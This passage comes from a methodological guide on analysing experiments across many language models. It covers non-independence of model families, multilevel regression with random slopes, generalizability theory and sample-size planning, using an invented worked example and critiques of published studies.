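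How much a common cause matters depends on the claim. It does no harm to a claim about how today's assistants behave, because they behave that way whatever the reason. A researcher who tests all twenty assistants in a defined population has measured the whole population, even if n_eff is 1.9. A small n_eff is a problem when the claim extends to models with different training, including future ones.

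For testing that wider claim, one model with unusual training data is more useful than several more assistants from well-known companies. A researcher could also train small models with and without the suspected text, as Parikh suggests doing for the examples that contain "serendipity". Disagreement between models is often more informative than agreement, because if two models learned from nearly the same text and only one shows a bias, the text cannot be the whole explanation.

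## How is variation between models and families estimated?

Disagreement between models is informative only once a study has measured it and separated it from noise. Studies usually do this with statistical methods for grouped data, and the result depends heavily on whether the unit of analysis is the trial, the model or the family. An invented example is easier to follow here than a real study because the reader can check every number by hand.

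Suppose a team wants to know whether adding "most people agree" makes assistants answer yes more often when asked if a statement is true. It tests 12 models, three from each of four families, and runs 1,000 yes-or-no trials per condition on each model. The effect is the increase in the share of yes answers, in percentage points.

| Family | Effects in its three models | Family average |
|---|---|---|
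| A | 24, 26, 22 | 24 |
| B | 4, 6, 2 | 4 |
| C | 5, 3, 7 | 5 |
| D | 3, 1, 5 | 3 |

### Counting trials, models or families

The simplest analysis pools all the answers, which gives 12,000 trials in each condition. If roughly half the answers are yes, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is

100 × √(0.25/12,000 + 0.25/12,000) = 0.65

The average effect is 9 points, so z is about 14. Luck in the drawing of tokens cannot plausibly explain a result that large.

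The team could instead treat the 12 models as the sample. Their effects have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so the standard error of the mean is 9.2/√12 = 2.7 and t is 3.4 with 11 degrees of freedom. This result is much weaker but still significant (p = 0.006). However, this approach effectively counts each family three times. The standard deviation among the three models in each family is only 2 points, and token sampling alone gives a single model's effect a standard error of 2.2 points. The models within a family therefore differ by no more than chance would produce, so the second and third models add almost no information about how the effect varies.

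Treating the families as the sample leaves four numbers: 24, 4, 5 and 3. The mean is still 9, but the standard deviation is 10.0 and the standard error is 5.0, so

t(3) = 9/5.0 = 1.79

with p = 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 25. The same data give overwhelming evidence or hardly any, depending on what the team counts.

Removing family A makes the evidence stronger, even though A has by far the largest effect. The remaining averages of 4, 5 and 3 have a mean of 4 and a standard error of 0.58, so t(2) = 6.9 and p = 0.02. Including family A raises the mean from 4 to 9 but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 10, and t depends on the ratio of the two. A family with an unusually strong effect in the expected direction can therefore make the average effect non-significant. The t value of 6.9 is also somewhat high by chance, because token sampling alone should give the family averages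 a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is larger than the observed 1.

The team can't drop A just because the result looks better without it, but it can repeat the analysis leaving out each family in turn, much as Parikh did in the One-Word Census. Leaving out B, C or D keeps t between 1.5 and 1.7, and only leaving out A changes t much. Readers learn more from this than from any single p-value, because it shows that three families have a small effect and one has a large one.

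### Predicting the next family

A forecast for an untested family is often more useful than an average over the tested ones. The true effect in a new family is μ + b, where μ is the average over all families and b is the new family's departure from it. The team's best forecast is its own mean, ȳ = 9. This forecast can miss because the new family departs from the average, with variance s², and because the team's mean is itself only an estimate of μ, with variance s²/k for k families. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to s²(1 + 1/k). The 95% prediction interval is therefore

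ȳ ± t* × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t* is the critical value of t with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With four families, 3.18 × 10.03 × √1.25 = 35.7, and the interval runs from about −27 to 45 points.

That range is almost too wide to use. It includes a 27-point decrease in agreement, although no tested model showed any decrease. The formula assumes that family effects follow a bell curve, which fits poorly with one value at 24 and three near 4. Perhaps most families have a small effect and a few have a large one, but four families are too few to tell. The interval is best read as a measure of how uncertain a prediction about a fifth family is when it is based on only four. Without A, the interval would run from −1 to 9 and A itself would fall far outside it, so close agreement among three families is a poor reason to trust a narrow forecast.

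| Analysis | Result | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Trials treated as independent | 9 points, z ≈ 14 | These 12 models on more trials of the same kind |
| Models as the sample | t(11) = 3.4 | Nothing safe, because models in one family are not separate draws |
| Families as the sample | 9 points, −7 to 25 | The average over a population of families |
| Prediction interval | −27 to 45 | The next family |
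| Families without A | 4 points, 1.5 to 6.5 | Families like B, C and D, if the team had a reason in advance to set A aside |

### Intercepts and slopes

Real studies have many prompts, unequal numbers of models per family and missing answers, so a t-test on four averages is no longer enough. Researchers then usually fit a multilevel regression (also called a mixed-effects model), which estimates variation at several levels at once. For one answer from model m, in family f, to prompt p, it can be written as

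y = (α + a_f + a_m + a_p) + (β + b_f + b_m + b_p)x + e

where x is 0 in the control condition and 1 in the treatment condition. The first bracket is the intercept. It consists of the average rate of yes answers in the control condition, α, and adjustments for the family, the model and the prompt. The second bracket is the slope, which consists of the average effect, β, and another set of adjustments. Everything left over goes into e. For yes-or-no data, researchers usually put the two brackets on the log-odds scale, so that predicted rates stay between 0 and 100%.

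The regression treats the adjustments at each level as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and estimates that distribution's standard deviation. For the slopes, the standard deviations are τ_F between families, τ_M between models in the same family, and τ_P between prompts. In the invented example, τ_F is about 10 points and τ_M is zero.

Each model belongs to one family, so models are nested within families. Every model receives every prompt, so models and prompts are crossed. Crossing makes comparisons between models more precise because a difficult prompt affects both models being compared, and researchers can compare them prompt by prompt. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on the same 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects. With a random intercept for subject only, the difference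 between two models had a standard error of 0.0157. Adding a random intercept for each question lowered it to 0.0130.

A random intercept allows language models to differ in how often they answer yes overall, and a random slope allows them to differ in how strongly the treatment affects them. Testing whether an effect is general requires random slopes. Many published analyses, like the one by Morosi and colleagues, include only random intercepts, which means treating the effect as equally large in every model.

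### How a small ICC can hide large differences

Suppose every model in the example says yes half the time in the control condition. Averaged over both conditions, family A then says yes 62% of the time and the other families about 52%. These averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 0.0025 in proportions, while single yes-or-no answers have a variance of about 0.25. A regression with intercepts but no slopes would therefore give an ICC of about 0.01 for families, even though the effect in A is five to eight times as large as in the others. The z for the average effect would also stay near 14, because intercepts account for differences in the overall rate of yes answers but not for differences in the effect.

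Real studies report small ICCs too. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier judgements in a conversation affect a language model's later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals. They judged 63 items, both alone and after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. Each measurement was the difference between a model's answers to an item after earlier judgements and its answers to the same item alone. On average, the earlier judgements moved answers about five percentage points towards "no", a standardised effect (d) of −0.17.

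Temkit reports an ICC of 0.026 for models and 0.066 for items, and correctly concludes that the choice of items matters more to an individual measurement than the choice of model. The ICC can also be used to calculate how much the effect varies between models, because the outcome is already a difference between conditions and the random intercept for a model is therefore its average effect. If 2.6% of the variance lies between models, the standard deviation between models is √0.026, or 0.16, of the total standard deviation. The average effect on the same scale is 0.17, so the standard deviation between models is about as large as the average effect.

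The results for individual models agree with this. They range from −0.34 in GPT-4.1 Nano to +0.19 in Qwen3 4B, and 10 of the 12 are statistically significant. If the 12 models were independent draws, the prediction interval for a new one would be roughly −0.54 to 0.20, and about one new model in six would shift the other way. Temkit describes Qwen3 4B as moving against the conversation, but the paper uses two sign conventions for its score, so we can conclude only that this model moved in the opposite direction from most of the others.

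A small ICC can reduce precision more than a larger one if its groups are larger. Temkit applies the design effect to items, since they have the larger ICC, and finds that the 8,387 measurements are equivalent to about 870 independent ones. But each model has about 699 measurements, compared with about 133 for each item. The design effect for models is therefore 1 + 698 × 0.026, or 19.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 440 independent measurements. The published confidence interval for the average, −0.21 to −0.13, comes from resampling items while keeping the same 12 models. An interval that treated the models as the sample would be roughly −0.27 to −0.07, which is two and a half times as wide but still excludes zero.

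The regression also has no slopes that vary by model, so it can't show whether the gap between the effects of a mostly-no history and a mostly-yes history differs across models.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can tell which words they produced themselves. In the main experiment, a model worked through a list of word pairs. The experimenters supplied the second word of some pairs, and the model produced the second word of the others. Later in the same conversation, the model had to say where each second word had come from. Without feedback, accuracy was 76% for supplied words and 38% for the model's own. With feedback after every trial, both were about 57%.

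The panel had four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two Llama models. The main analysis uses fixed effects for these six models, so Ranjan and colleagues write that their estimates of differences between models are "specific to these six". As a check, they replaced the fixed effects with a random intercept for each model, and all the main results held. They were almost bound to hold, because a random intercept lets models differ in overall accuracy but not in their response to feedback. The test statistic for the influence of feedback on the gap between the two kinds of word went from 2,734.1 to 2,734.7.

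The results for individual models suggest that they do respond differently. With the shorter lists, feedback slightly improved how well Llama 3.3 distinguished the two kinds of word, from 2.01 to 2.28 on a scale where 0 is chance. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, meaning it systematically gave the wrong answer. The restriction to six models is therefore a better guide to how widely the findings apply than the check with random intercepts. The paper also reports an ICC of 0.031, but this is for repeated runs of the experiment and does not measure how much models differ.

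### Fitting slopes with few models

An average close to zero can hide effects that run in opposite directions. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) studied accuracy rather than psychology, using seven open-weight models and 63 languages. One predictor was the number of tokens a model needs per word of a language, since splitting words into many pieces might make reasoning harder. Averaged over models, this had no clear relation to reasoning scores. But the slopes for individual models had a standard deviation of about 6 accuracy points, so the slope is probably positive in some models and negative in others. This variation in slopes accounted for 12.1% of the variance in scores, almost as much as the overall differences between models (12.7%). A regression without separate slopes for each model would have made tokenisation seem unimportant.

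Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that with only seven models, their statistical assumptions pull each model's slope strongly towards the average. The estimates for particular models are therefore less certain. The study supports the claim that the slopes vary, but not a ranking of the models by sensitivity.

Researchers sometimes try to include slopes and fail. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave nine models Mandarin sentences to translate, along with a new definition of one word. A prompt might state that the word for "programmer" means "apple". The models used the new meaning in 64% of translations when the sentence suited the old meaning, and in 86% when it suited the new one. The regression gives an odds ratio of 8.26 for this difference (95% interval 7.77 to 8.79).

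That interval is very narrow for nine models from five families, because the regression has a random intercept for each model but no random slopes. Wu and colleagues tried adding them, but the fits were singular in every dataset. A fit is singular when the software estimates a variance at exactly zero or a correlation at exactly plus or minus one, usually because the regression has more terms than the data can support. Their versions let the effects of context, prompt framing and word frequency all vary by model, and included every correlation between the levels of each factor. In the first experiment, this meant estimating 24 variances and covariances from nine models. A single random slope for context would have been much easier to fit. They could also have calculated the context effect separately for each model and analysed the nine results.

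A singular fit is not evidence that models respond alike. Mandujano Reyes simulated data with weak clustering and found that the software could still estimate the variances as zero. The analysis then silently becomes an ordinary regression that ignores clustering. Wu and colleagues report the failed attempts, so readers can see that their published interval applies to the nine models in the panel and is probably too narrow for a model outside it.

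### The case against a random term for models

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, leave out the random intercept for models. They measured how often 18 models gave comfort instead of the practical help a user had requested, and compared four tiers of model, including frontier models and small open-weight ones. Their regression has a fixed effect for tier and a random intercept for each scenario. They argue that a random intercept for models would be partly confounded with tier, since each tier has only three to seven models, and would make the test too conservative.

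Ariel and Laban are right that so few models give an imprecise estimate of the variance within a tier. But tier is a property of a model, so a comparison of tiers has at most 18 independent units, however many answers each model gives. Models within a tier differ for many reasons, and across the whole panel the failure rate on the critical scenarios ranged from 0% to 37.7%. Unless the test accounts for this variation, the peculiarities of a few models can look like a difference between tiers. If the conclusion is about frontier models in general, the more conservative test is the correct one. Ariel and Laban also checked the result with robust standard errors, but they clustered these by scenario, which still doesn't account for variation between models.

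Their broader finding, that more capable models fail less often, has better support. For 15 of the models, they correlated the failure rate with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on competing answers. The rank correlation was −0.71, and this analysis does count each model only once.

Ariel and Laban's defence would be sound if their claim were only about their 18 models, because fixed effects are enough for that. But readers may take a comparison of tiers to apply to other models too.

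### CogBench: 35 models, mostly from one lineage

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to account statistically for models being related. They gave 35 models seven experiments from cognitive psychology and derived ten measures of behaviour. One experiment measures risk-taking by having the model inflate an imaginary balloon to earn money, all of which it loses if the balloon bursts. Another measures metacognition. The model chooses between two slot machines whose payouts switch from time to time and rates its confidence after each choice, and the measure is how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

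The regressions predicted these scores from features of the models, such as the number of parameters, whether developers had used human feedback in training, and whether the weights were open. Some of the models were tuned versions of others, so Coda-Forno and colleagues grouped models that shared a base, such as LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version.

Larger models performed better overall and were more "model-based", meaning that they planned using the structure of the task instead of repeating actions that had been rewarded. Models trained with human feedback tended to have better metacognition. Open models took fewer risks than proprietary ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the hidden instructions in proprietary products to make those models more cautious.

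The paper gives each coefficient with a "±" figure that it does not define. In three of the four results, this figure is 1.96 times the standard error (the coefficient divided by its z), so it is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The three coefficients are 0.481 ± 0.22 for size and model-based planning, 0.461 ± 0.15 for human feedback and metacognition, and −0.612 ± 0.11 for open weights and risk-taking. The fourth result, for size and overall performance, is printed as 0.277 ± 0.39 with a z of 14.1. That interval would include zero, which is incompatible with so large a z. A z of 14.1 corresponds to ± 0.039, so the printed figure probably has a misplaced decimal point.

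A bigger problem is that 24 of the 35 models in the panel descend from LLaMA-2, according to the paper's table. Three of these are base models and 21 are tuned versions, including ten for processing longer texts. The paper does not specify whether the three sizes of LLaMA-2 form one group or three. If they form three, the regression treats the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions as no more alike than either is to GPT-4.

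Grouping also helps some comparisons much more than others. It helps estimate the effect of human feedback, because models with and without it share a base. But all six open models with this training descend from LLaMA-2, so the comparison within groups describes only one lineage. Grouping doesn't help compare open and proprietary models, because no group contains both. That comparison depends on six proprietary models from three companies, and the well-known models that the paper describes in detail either never risked anything or always risked everything. A z of −11.4 greatly overstates the evidence these six models provide about proprietary models in general.

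The result on model size depends partly on estimates. The table lists GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that some of these details are only correct to the best of their knowledge and that errors could affect the regressions.

### Other ways to handle families

A regression can give each family its own fixed effect, or indicator, instead of treating families as draws from a population. In the invented example, the four families clearly differ (F(3, 8) = 75.5). The effect in family A is 24 points (95% interval 21 to 27), which is 19 to 21 points larger than the effects in the other three families. Those three differ from one another by at most 2 points. This is the best analysis for a claim about four named families, but it does not estimate the effect in a fifth.

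Indicators also allow many pairwise comparisons, with six pairs among four models or four families. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four models with no real differences, uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one significant difference in 19% of simulations. A correction for multiple comparisons reduced this to about 4%. The same correction applies to comparisons between families.

In a random-effects meta-analysis, researchers estimate the effect and its standard error separately for each model or family, then combine the estimates as though they came from separate published studies. This is convenient when models need different templates or when one large regression will not fit, as in the translation study. In the example, Q for the four family averages is 181, against an expected value of 3. The estimate of τ is 10 points, and I² is 98%.

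The value of τ is much more useful than I² because, as Klein and colleagues warned, I² rises as samples grow. With only 50 trials per condition for each model, the estimate of τ would still be about 10 on average, but I² would fall to about 75%. Researchers should also check how their software calculates the confidence interval for the average effect. The common method, based on the normal distribution, gives −1 to 19, but with only four families the interval should use the t distribution, which gives −7 to 25.

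Bayesian regression starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses which values of τ are plausible before the researchers see the data. It averages over many possible values of τ, so the estimate does not collapse to exactly zero as it can in a singular fit. This is probably part of the reason why Uppadhyay and colleagues could keep slopes with seven models. The regression estimates each family's effect as a compromise between its own average and the overall mean, with a weight on its own average of

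τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the family's average, about 1.3 points in the example. If τ is 10, the estimate for A hardly moves, from 24 to 23.8. If the prior holds τ near 2, on the grounds that effects rarely vary much, the estimate falls to 19.6. Four families contain little information about τ, so the prior can change the answer, and a careful team would report the results under several.

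Permutation tests do not assume a normal distribution. If the phrase has no effect in the population of families, and chance departures are equally likely in both directions, each family's average could as easily have been negative as positive. Four families have 16 possible patterns of signs. The observed pattern, all positive, is one of the two most extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. This is the smallest value possible with four families, so the test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however strong the effect.

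Shuffling within families is more useful for testing a feature that varies inside each family, such as size. Suppose the table at the beginning lists each family's models from smallest to largest. Between the smallest and largest models, the effect falls by 2 points in A and B and rises by 2 in C and D, so the average change is zero. If the average change were larger, the team could shuffle the size labels within each family, which gives 6⁴ or 1,296 arrangements, and count how many produce a change at least as large. A's high average effect doesn't influence this test, because the labels move only within families. Shuffling labels across the whole panel would confuse size with family if most of the large models came from A.

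### Borrowing the family tree from linguistics

Most of these methods treat two models as either members of the same family or unrelated, and treat all members of a family as equally close. Linguists have had to deal with the same simplification. Spanish and Italian share many features because both inherited them from Latin, so they are not independent examples of how languages develop. Spanish and Russian are also related, but much more distantly.

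Linguists have therefore adopted a method from evolutionary biology in which the family tree supplies the expected covariances. In a study of language models, the departures of all the models from the average effect, u, would follow

u ~ N(0, σ²C)

where each entry of the matrix C is the share of their history that two models have in common. It is 1 for a model with itself, 0 for two models with no common ancestor, and perhaps 0.8 for two models tuned from the same base. A random effect for family is the special case in which every pair within a family has the same value. With the full matrix, a large group of close relatives counts for little more than one model. An additional parameter, Pagel's λ, multiplies all the entries off the diagonal and shows how much the tree matters. At λ = 0, related models are no more alike than unrelated ones, and at λ = 1 they are exactly as alike as the tree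 predicts.

No study of language-model psychology seems to have used such a matrix. CogBench comes closest, as it groups models that share a base. Yax and colleagues used the distances between models in their tree to predict benchmark scores, but not to correct a psychological result for relatedness.

Language models would cause problems for the method that languages mostly don't. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, have two parents, so they don't fit on a family tree. A matrix based on similarity of outputs could handle such cases, but it would be circular if the outputs included the behaviour under study, because models would then count as related partly because they show the same effect. Ancestry might also be the wrong measure if an effect comes from similar post-training at unrelated companies.

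CogBench would be a good place to try the method because its table lists the parent of nearly every tuned model, so a researcher could build the matrix from public information. A reanalysis could test whether the link between human feedback and metacognition holds when 24 of the 35 models are treated as close relatives.

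## How many families, models, prompts and runs does a study need?

Estimates of how much an effect varies between families, models and prompts also show where extra calls to a model would add the most precision. Many researchers plan studies as if each answer came from a different participant. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four chatbots, and one of its power calculations, which assumed independent observations, called for 796 observations per condition. The paper describes this calculation as only an approximate benchmark. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents a theorem that power rises with the number of responses, so that 1,000 answers would detect even a small effect more than 99.9% of the time. That is correct for one model answering one prompt, but extra answers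 do not reduce the variation between models or between prompts.

### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to plan measurements with several sources of error. Each source, such as the choice of prompt or model, is called a facet. Researchers first run a generalizability study (G-study), usually a small pilot that tests every combination of facet levels, to estimate how much variance each facet contributes. They then carry out a decision study (D-study), a calculation that uses these estimates to project how precise other designs would be.

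Suppose a team tests F families, M models from each, P prompts and R runs of each prompt per condition. If every model receives every prompt, the variance of the average effect is

τ_F²/F + τ_M²/(FM) + τ_P²/P + s²/(FMPR)

As in the multilevel regression, τ_F, τ_M and τ_P are the standard deviations of the effect between families, between models in one family and between prompts. The remaining variance, s², is the noise in a single run, where a run is one answer in the treatment condition minus one in the control condition. Each term is divided by the number of separate draws from that source. The prompt term is divided only by P because all the models share the same prompts, so adding models cannot correct for an unusual set of prompts.

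For example, let τ_F² = 25, τ_M² = 9, τ_P² = 16 and s² = 5,000, all in squared percentage points. The effect then has a standard deviation of 5 points between families, 3 between models in a family and 4 between prompts. Yes-or-no answers give this value of s² when about half are yes.

| Families × models × prompts × runs | Family term | Model term | Prompt term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
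| 2 × 10 × 5 × 100 | 12.5 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 × 2 × 5 × 100 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 × 2 × 20 × 25 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 × 10 × 5 × 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 4.0 |

The first three designs each use 10,000 calls per condition, and the third is about twice as precise as the first. The fourth uses 100,000 calls and is hardly more precise than the first, because three quarters of the variance in the first design comes from having only two families.

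The table still makes the two-family designs look better than they are, because it treats the variances as known. A team that has to estimate τ_F² from two families has one degree of freedom, so the critical value of t is 12.7, compared with 2.26 for ten families.

The formula leaves out two interactions. A wording may have a strong effect on Qwen models and a weak one on Llama models, or it may affect two models in the same family differently. Including these interactions would add the terms τ_FP²/(FP) and τ_MP²/(FMP). If both variances were 16, the standard error of the first design would rise from 4.1 to 4.3, and that of the third would stay at 2.1. Leaving the interactions out therefore matters little when a team estimates an average, but it can matter a lot when the team compares families.

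### Estimates from models that rate or judge

Two papers from 2026 apply the theory mainly to language models that score text. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English. Three models rated each request five times with each of four versions of the instructions. Differences between the requests made up 67.5% of the variance. The largest source of error was disagreement between models about which requests were better (9.5%). Variation between runs and unexplained error together made up 6.7%.

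In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. That agreement is only weak evidence that another model or prompt would rank the requests the same way. The generalizability coefficient measures this more directly. It is the variance between requests divided by the sum of that variance and the error that changes their order. The coefficient was 0.74 for a single rating. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, but four ratings from two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Kishore recommends spreading calls across models and prompts, with six to ten carefully checked wordings. The figures only illustrate the method, since Kishore chose the variances used to generate the data.

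In one analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged whether 141 responses from a safety benchmark were safe. The choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for 12.4%. Compared with one judge and one prompt, using three of each would reduce the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many judgments. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would require 120 times as many judgments as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

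The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable because Kishore divides up the variance of a single rating, while Messing divides up the variance of an average, in which most of the noise between runs cancels out. In Messing's data, this noise was large for individual responses but accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

Messing also shows that more data can make an interval more misleading. In simulations based on votes between pairs of chatbot answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time when the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt.

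The method also works for studies in which models are the subjects, but the percentages do not carry over. Disagreements among models are errors to average out when the models are raters, but they are part of the result in a multi-model study. A study of effects also needs the variances of the effect itself, so the pilot has to include both conditions. Researchers can still follow Messing's general advice to run a small crossed pilot with the models and prompts under consideration, and then add more of whatever contributes the most error.

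One of Messing's analyses does treat models as test-takers. Three models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, and differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average accuracy. Differences between four wordings of the instructions accounted for 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%. A team therefore has to decide which prompts count as equivalent before it can estimate τ_P².

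### Estimates from models as subjects

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten prompts, 100 times each, and scored the answers for both originality and number of ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
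|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model × prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Runs | 11% | 34% |

A team measuring originality would need many prompts, while a team counting ideas could use fewer prompts and would benefit more from extra runs. A pilot that measures one outcome may therefore be a poor guide to another, even with the same models and task. The prompts included a creative persona and a worked example, so ordinary rewordings would probably produce less variance in originality. The 12 models came from only eight developers, and the analysis has no separate term for model family.

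Interactions can be much larger than this. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a measure of whether models detect a test. Researchers record a model's internal activations for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that resemble ordinary use, then score how well the difference separates new examples of the two kinds. Noël paired each of six wordings of the test prompt with each of six wordings of the ordinary prompt, and applied the 36 pairs to four sizes of Qwen2.5.

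Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The interaction between model and prompt accounted for much more, because different pairs of wordings ranked the models differently. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the pair. An unlimited number of test items would raise the generalizability coefficient only from 0.018 to 0.021, whereas an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541.

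Noël estimates that a dependable ranking needs about nine pairs of wordings, if models differ as much as published scores suggest. A similar calculation for another family, OLMo-2, gave ten. Both estimates are based on internal activations in four models per family, so they are not a rule for behavioural experiments. But in a wider analysis of seven models, the interaction between family and prompt accounted for 9.3% of the variance, while the estimated variance between families was zero. A comparison using only one prompt could therefore easily have reported a family difference.

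### When to stop adding runs

Rewording a prompt usually affects results more than rerunning it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered questions from three benchmarks, with each question worded in seven equivalent ways. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to a question differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. On one benchmark, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed 6.6% of the time between runs and 17.2% of the time between wordings.

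A simple rule is to stop adding runs once the run term is below a tenth of the total variance. At that point, even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by only about 5%. In the 10 × 2 × 20 × 25 design, the run term is 12% of the total, and unlimited runs would lower the standard error from 2.1 to 1.9.

If new prompts cost nothing, the formula would always favour a new prompt over another run of an old one. In practice, somebody has to write each prompt and check that it still tests the same thing. If that work costs as much as c calls per condition, the most efficient number of runs is

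R = √(c s²/τ_P²) / (FM)

With 20 models and the variances from the example, R is about 28 if a prompt costs as much as 1,000 calls and about 9 if it costs as much as 100. A pilot needs at least two runs of each prompt on each model to separate noise between runs from interactions.

These rules are for estimating an average. Comparing individual prompts or questions can take many more runs. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many brands models mention in their answers and recommends calculating the number of runs from a pilot:

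n = 4 × (variance between runs) / (variance between the prompts compared)

This number gives a reliability of 0.8. Five runs were ample to tell 250 different questions apart, with a reliability of 0.96. For five versions of one question about gifts, the reliability was only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations because they were based on results from synthetic data.

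Experiments with people show a similar pattern. *How Many Participants?* (Miller, 2023) used real data to simulate studies of 19 reaction-time effects, keeping the total number of trials constant. For most effects, testing many people with few trials each gave more power than testing few people with many trials.

### The shortage of families

Testing more families is the best way to improve precision in the example. With τ_F = 5, the standard error cannot fall below 2.2 points with five families or 1.1 with twenty, however many prompts and runs the team adds. However, few independent families exist. The European Open Source AI Index lists Xwin-LM, BELLE and UltraLM as separate models from three organisations, but all three are built on Llama models. Geitje is built on Mistral 7B, and Claire on Falcon-7B. Resemblances between models from different developers reduce the effective number of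 families further.

Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a breastfeeding programme in a region with 40 midwifery teams, 20 in each arm of the trial. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take 385 women per arm if women were assigned individually. When teams are assigned instead, the number of teams per arm must exceed 385 multiplied by the intraclass correlation. At a correlation of 0.005, the product is 1.9, and 22 women per team are enough. At 0.07, it is 27, so no number of women would be enough with 20 teams per arm, and the smallest detectable rise is about 12 percentage points.

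This limit is especially severe for comparisons between types of family, such as open and closed ones, because each family belongs to only one group. With five families in each group and τ_F = 5, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points even with unlimited models, prompts and runs. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were about 10 points or more.

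Adding more families also cannot remove a bias that they all share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variance in the error, and much of the error was common to the models. Kishore gave the simulated raters a bias towards longer texts, and the generalizability coefficient rose because they all shared it.

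### When to treat models as fixed

When a claim covers only the models tested, the team should treat them as fixed, which removes the family and model terms from the formula. In the example, this lowers the standard error from 4.1 to 1.9 in the first design and from 2.1 to 1.1 in the third. The same change raises Kishore's coefficient for four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98. The gain in precision comes entirely from making a narrower claim, so the team should choose its claim before it sees the results.

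*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) follows this logic in comparing three models under two prompting styles. Its power calculation gave a required total of 158 runs, and the study collected at least 49 for each of the six combinations of model and prompting style. That can be enough to compare those three models under those prompts.

Having very few models is another reason to treat them as fixed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) suggests using at least about 20 models to get stable estimates of variance. For studies with very few models, Lin advises describing the tested models and generalising over prompts instead, since researchers can write more prompts. Researchers should therefore normally treat prompts as random even when they treat models as fixed.

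### Planning to compare two families

A test for a difference between two named families needs another formula. The families are fixed, so τ_F² drops out, and the average effect of each prompt cancels if both families receive the same prompts. The interaction between family and prompt remains. Leaving out the smaller interaction between model and prompt, the variance of the difference is

2 × [τ_M²/M + τ_FP²/P + s²/(MPR)]

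Suppose a team uses the same 10,000 calls per condition to compare two families, with five models from each, 20 prompts and 50 runs. If τ_FP² is 8, the standard error of the difference between the families is 2.5 points. With only ten models, the true difference would have to be about 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Under the variances in the example, only about one pair of families in four differs by that much.

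The best design for estimating an average effect is a poor one for comparing individual families. With ten families of two models each, 20 prompts and 25 runs, the standard error is 2.1 points for the average effect but 4.4 points for the difference between any two families. A sensible approach is to test many families first and, if one stands out, run a second study with more models from that family and from a comparison family. The second study needs new prompts and new data, because the most extreme result in the first study is probably partly due to chance.

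If the claim covers only the ten models tested, the τ_M² term also drops out, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect falls to about 5 points. The larger figure applies if the claim extends to other models in the two families, including their next releases.

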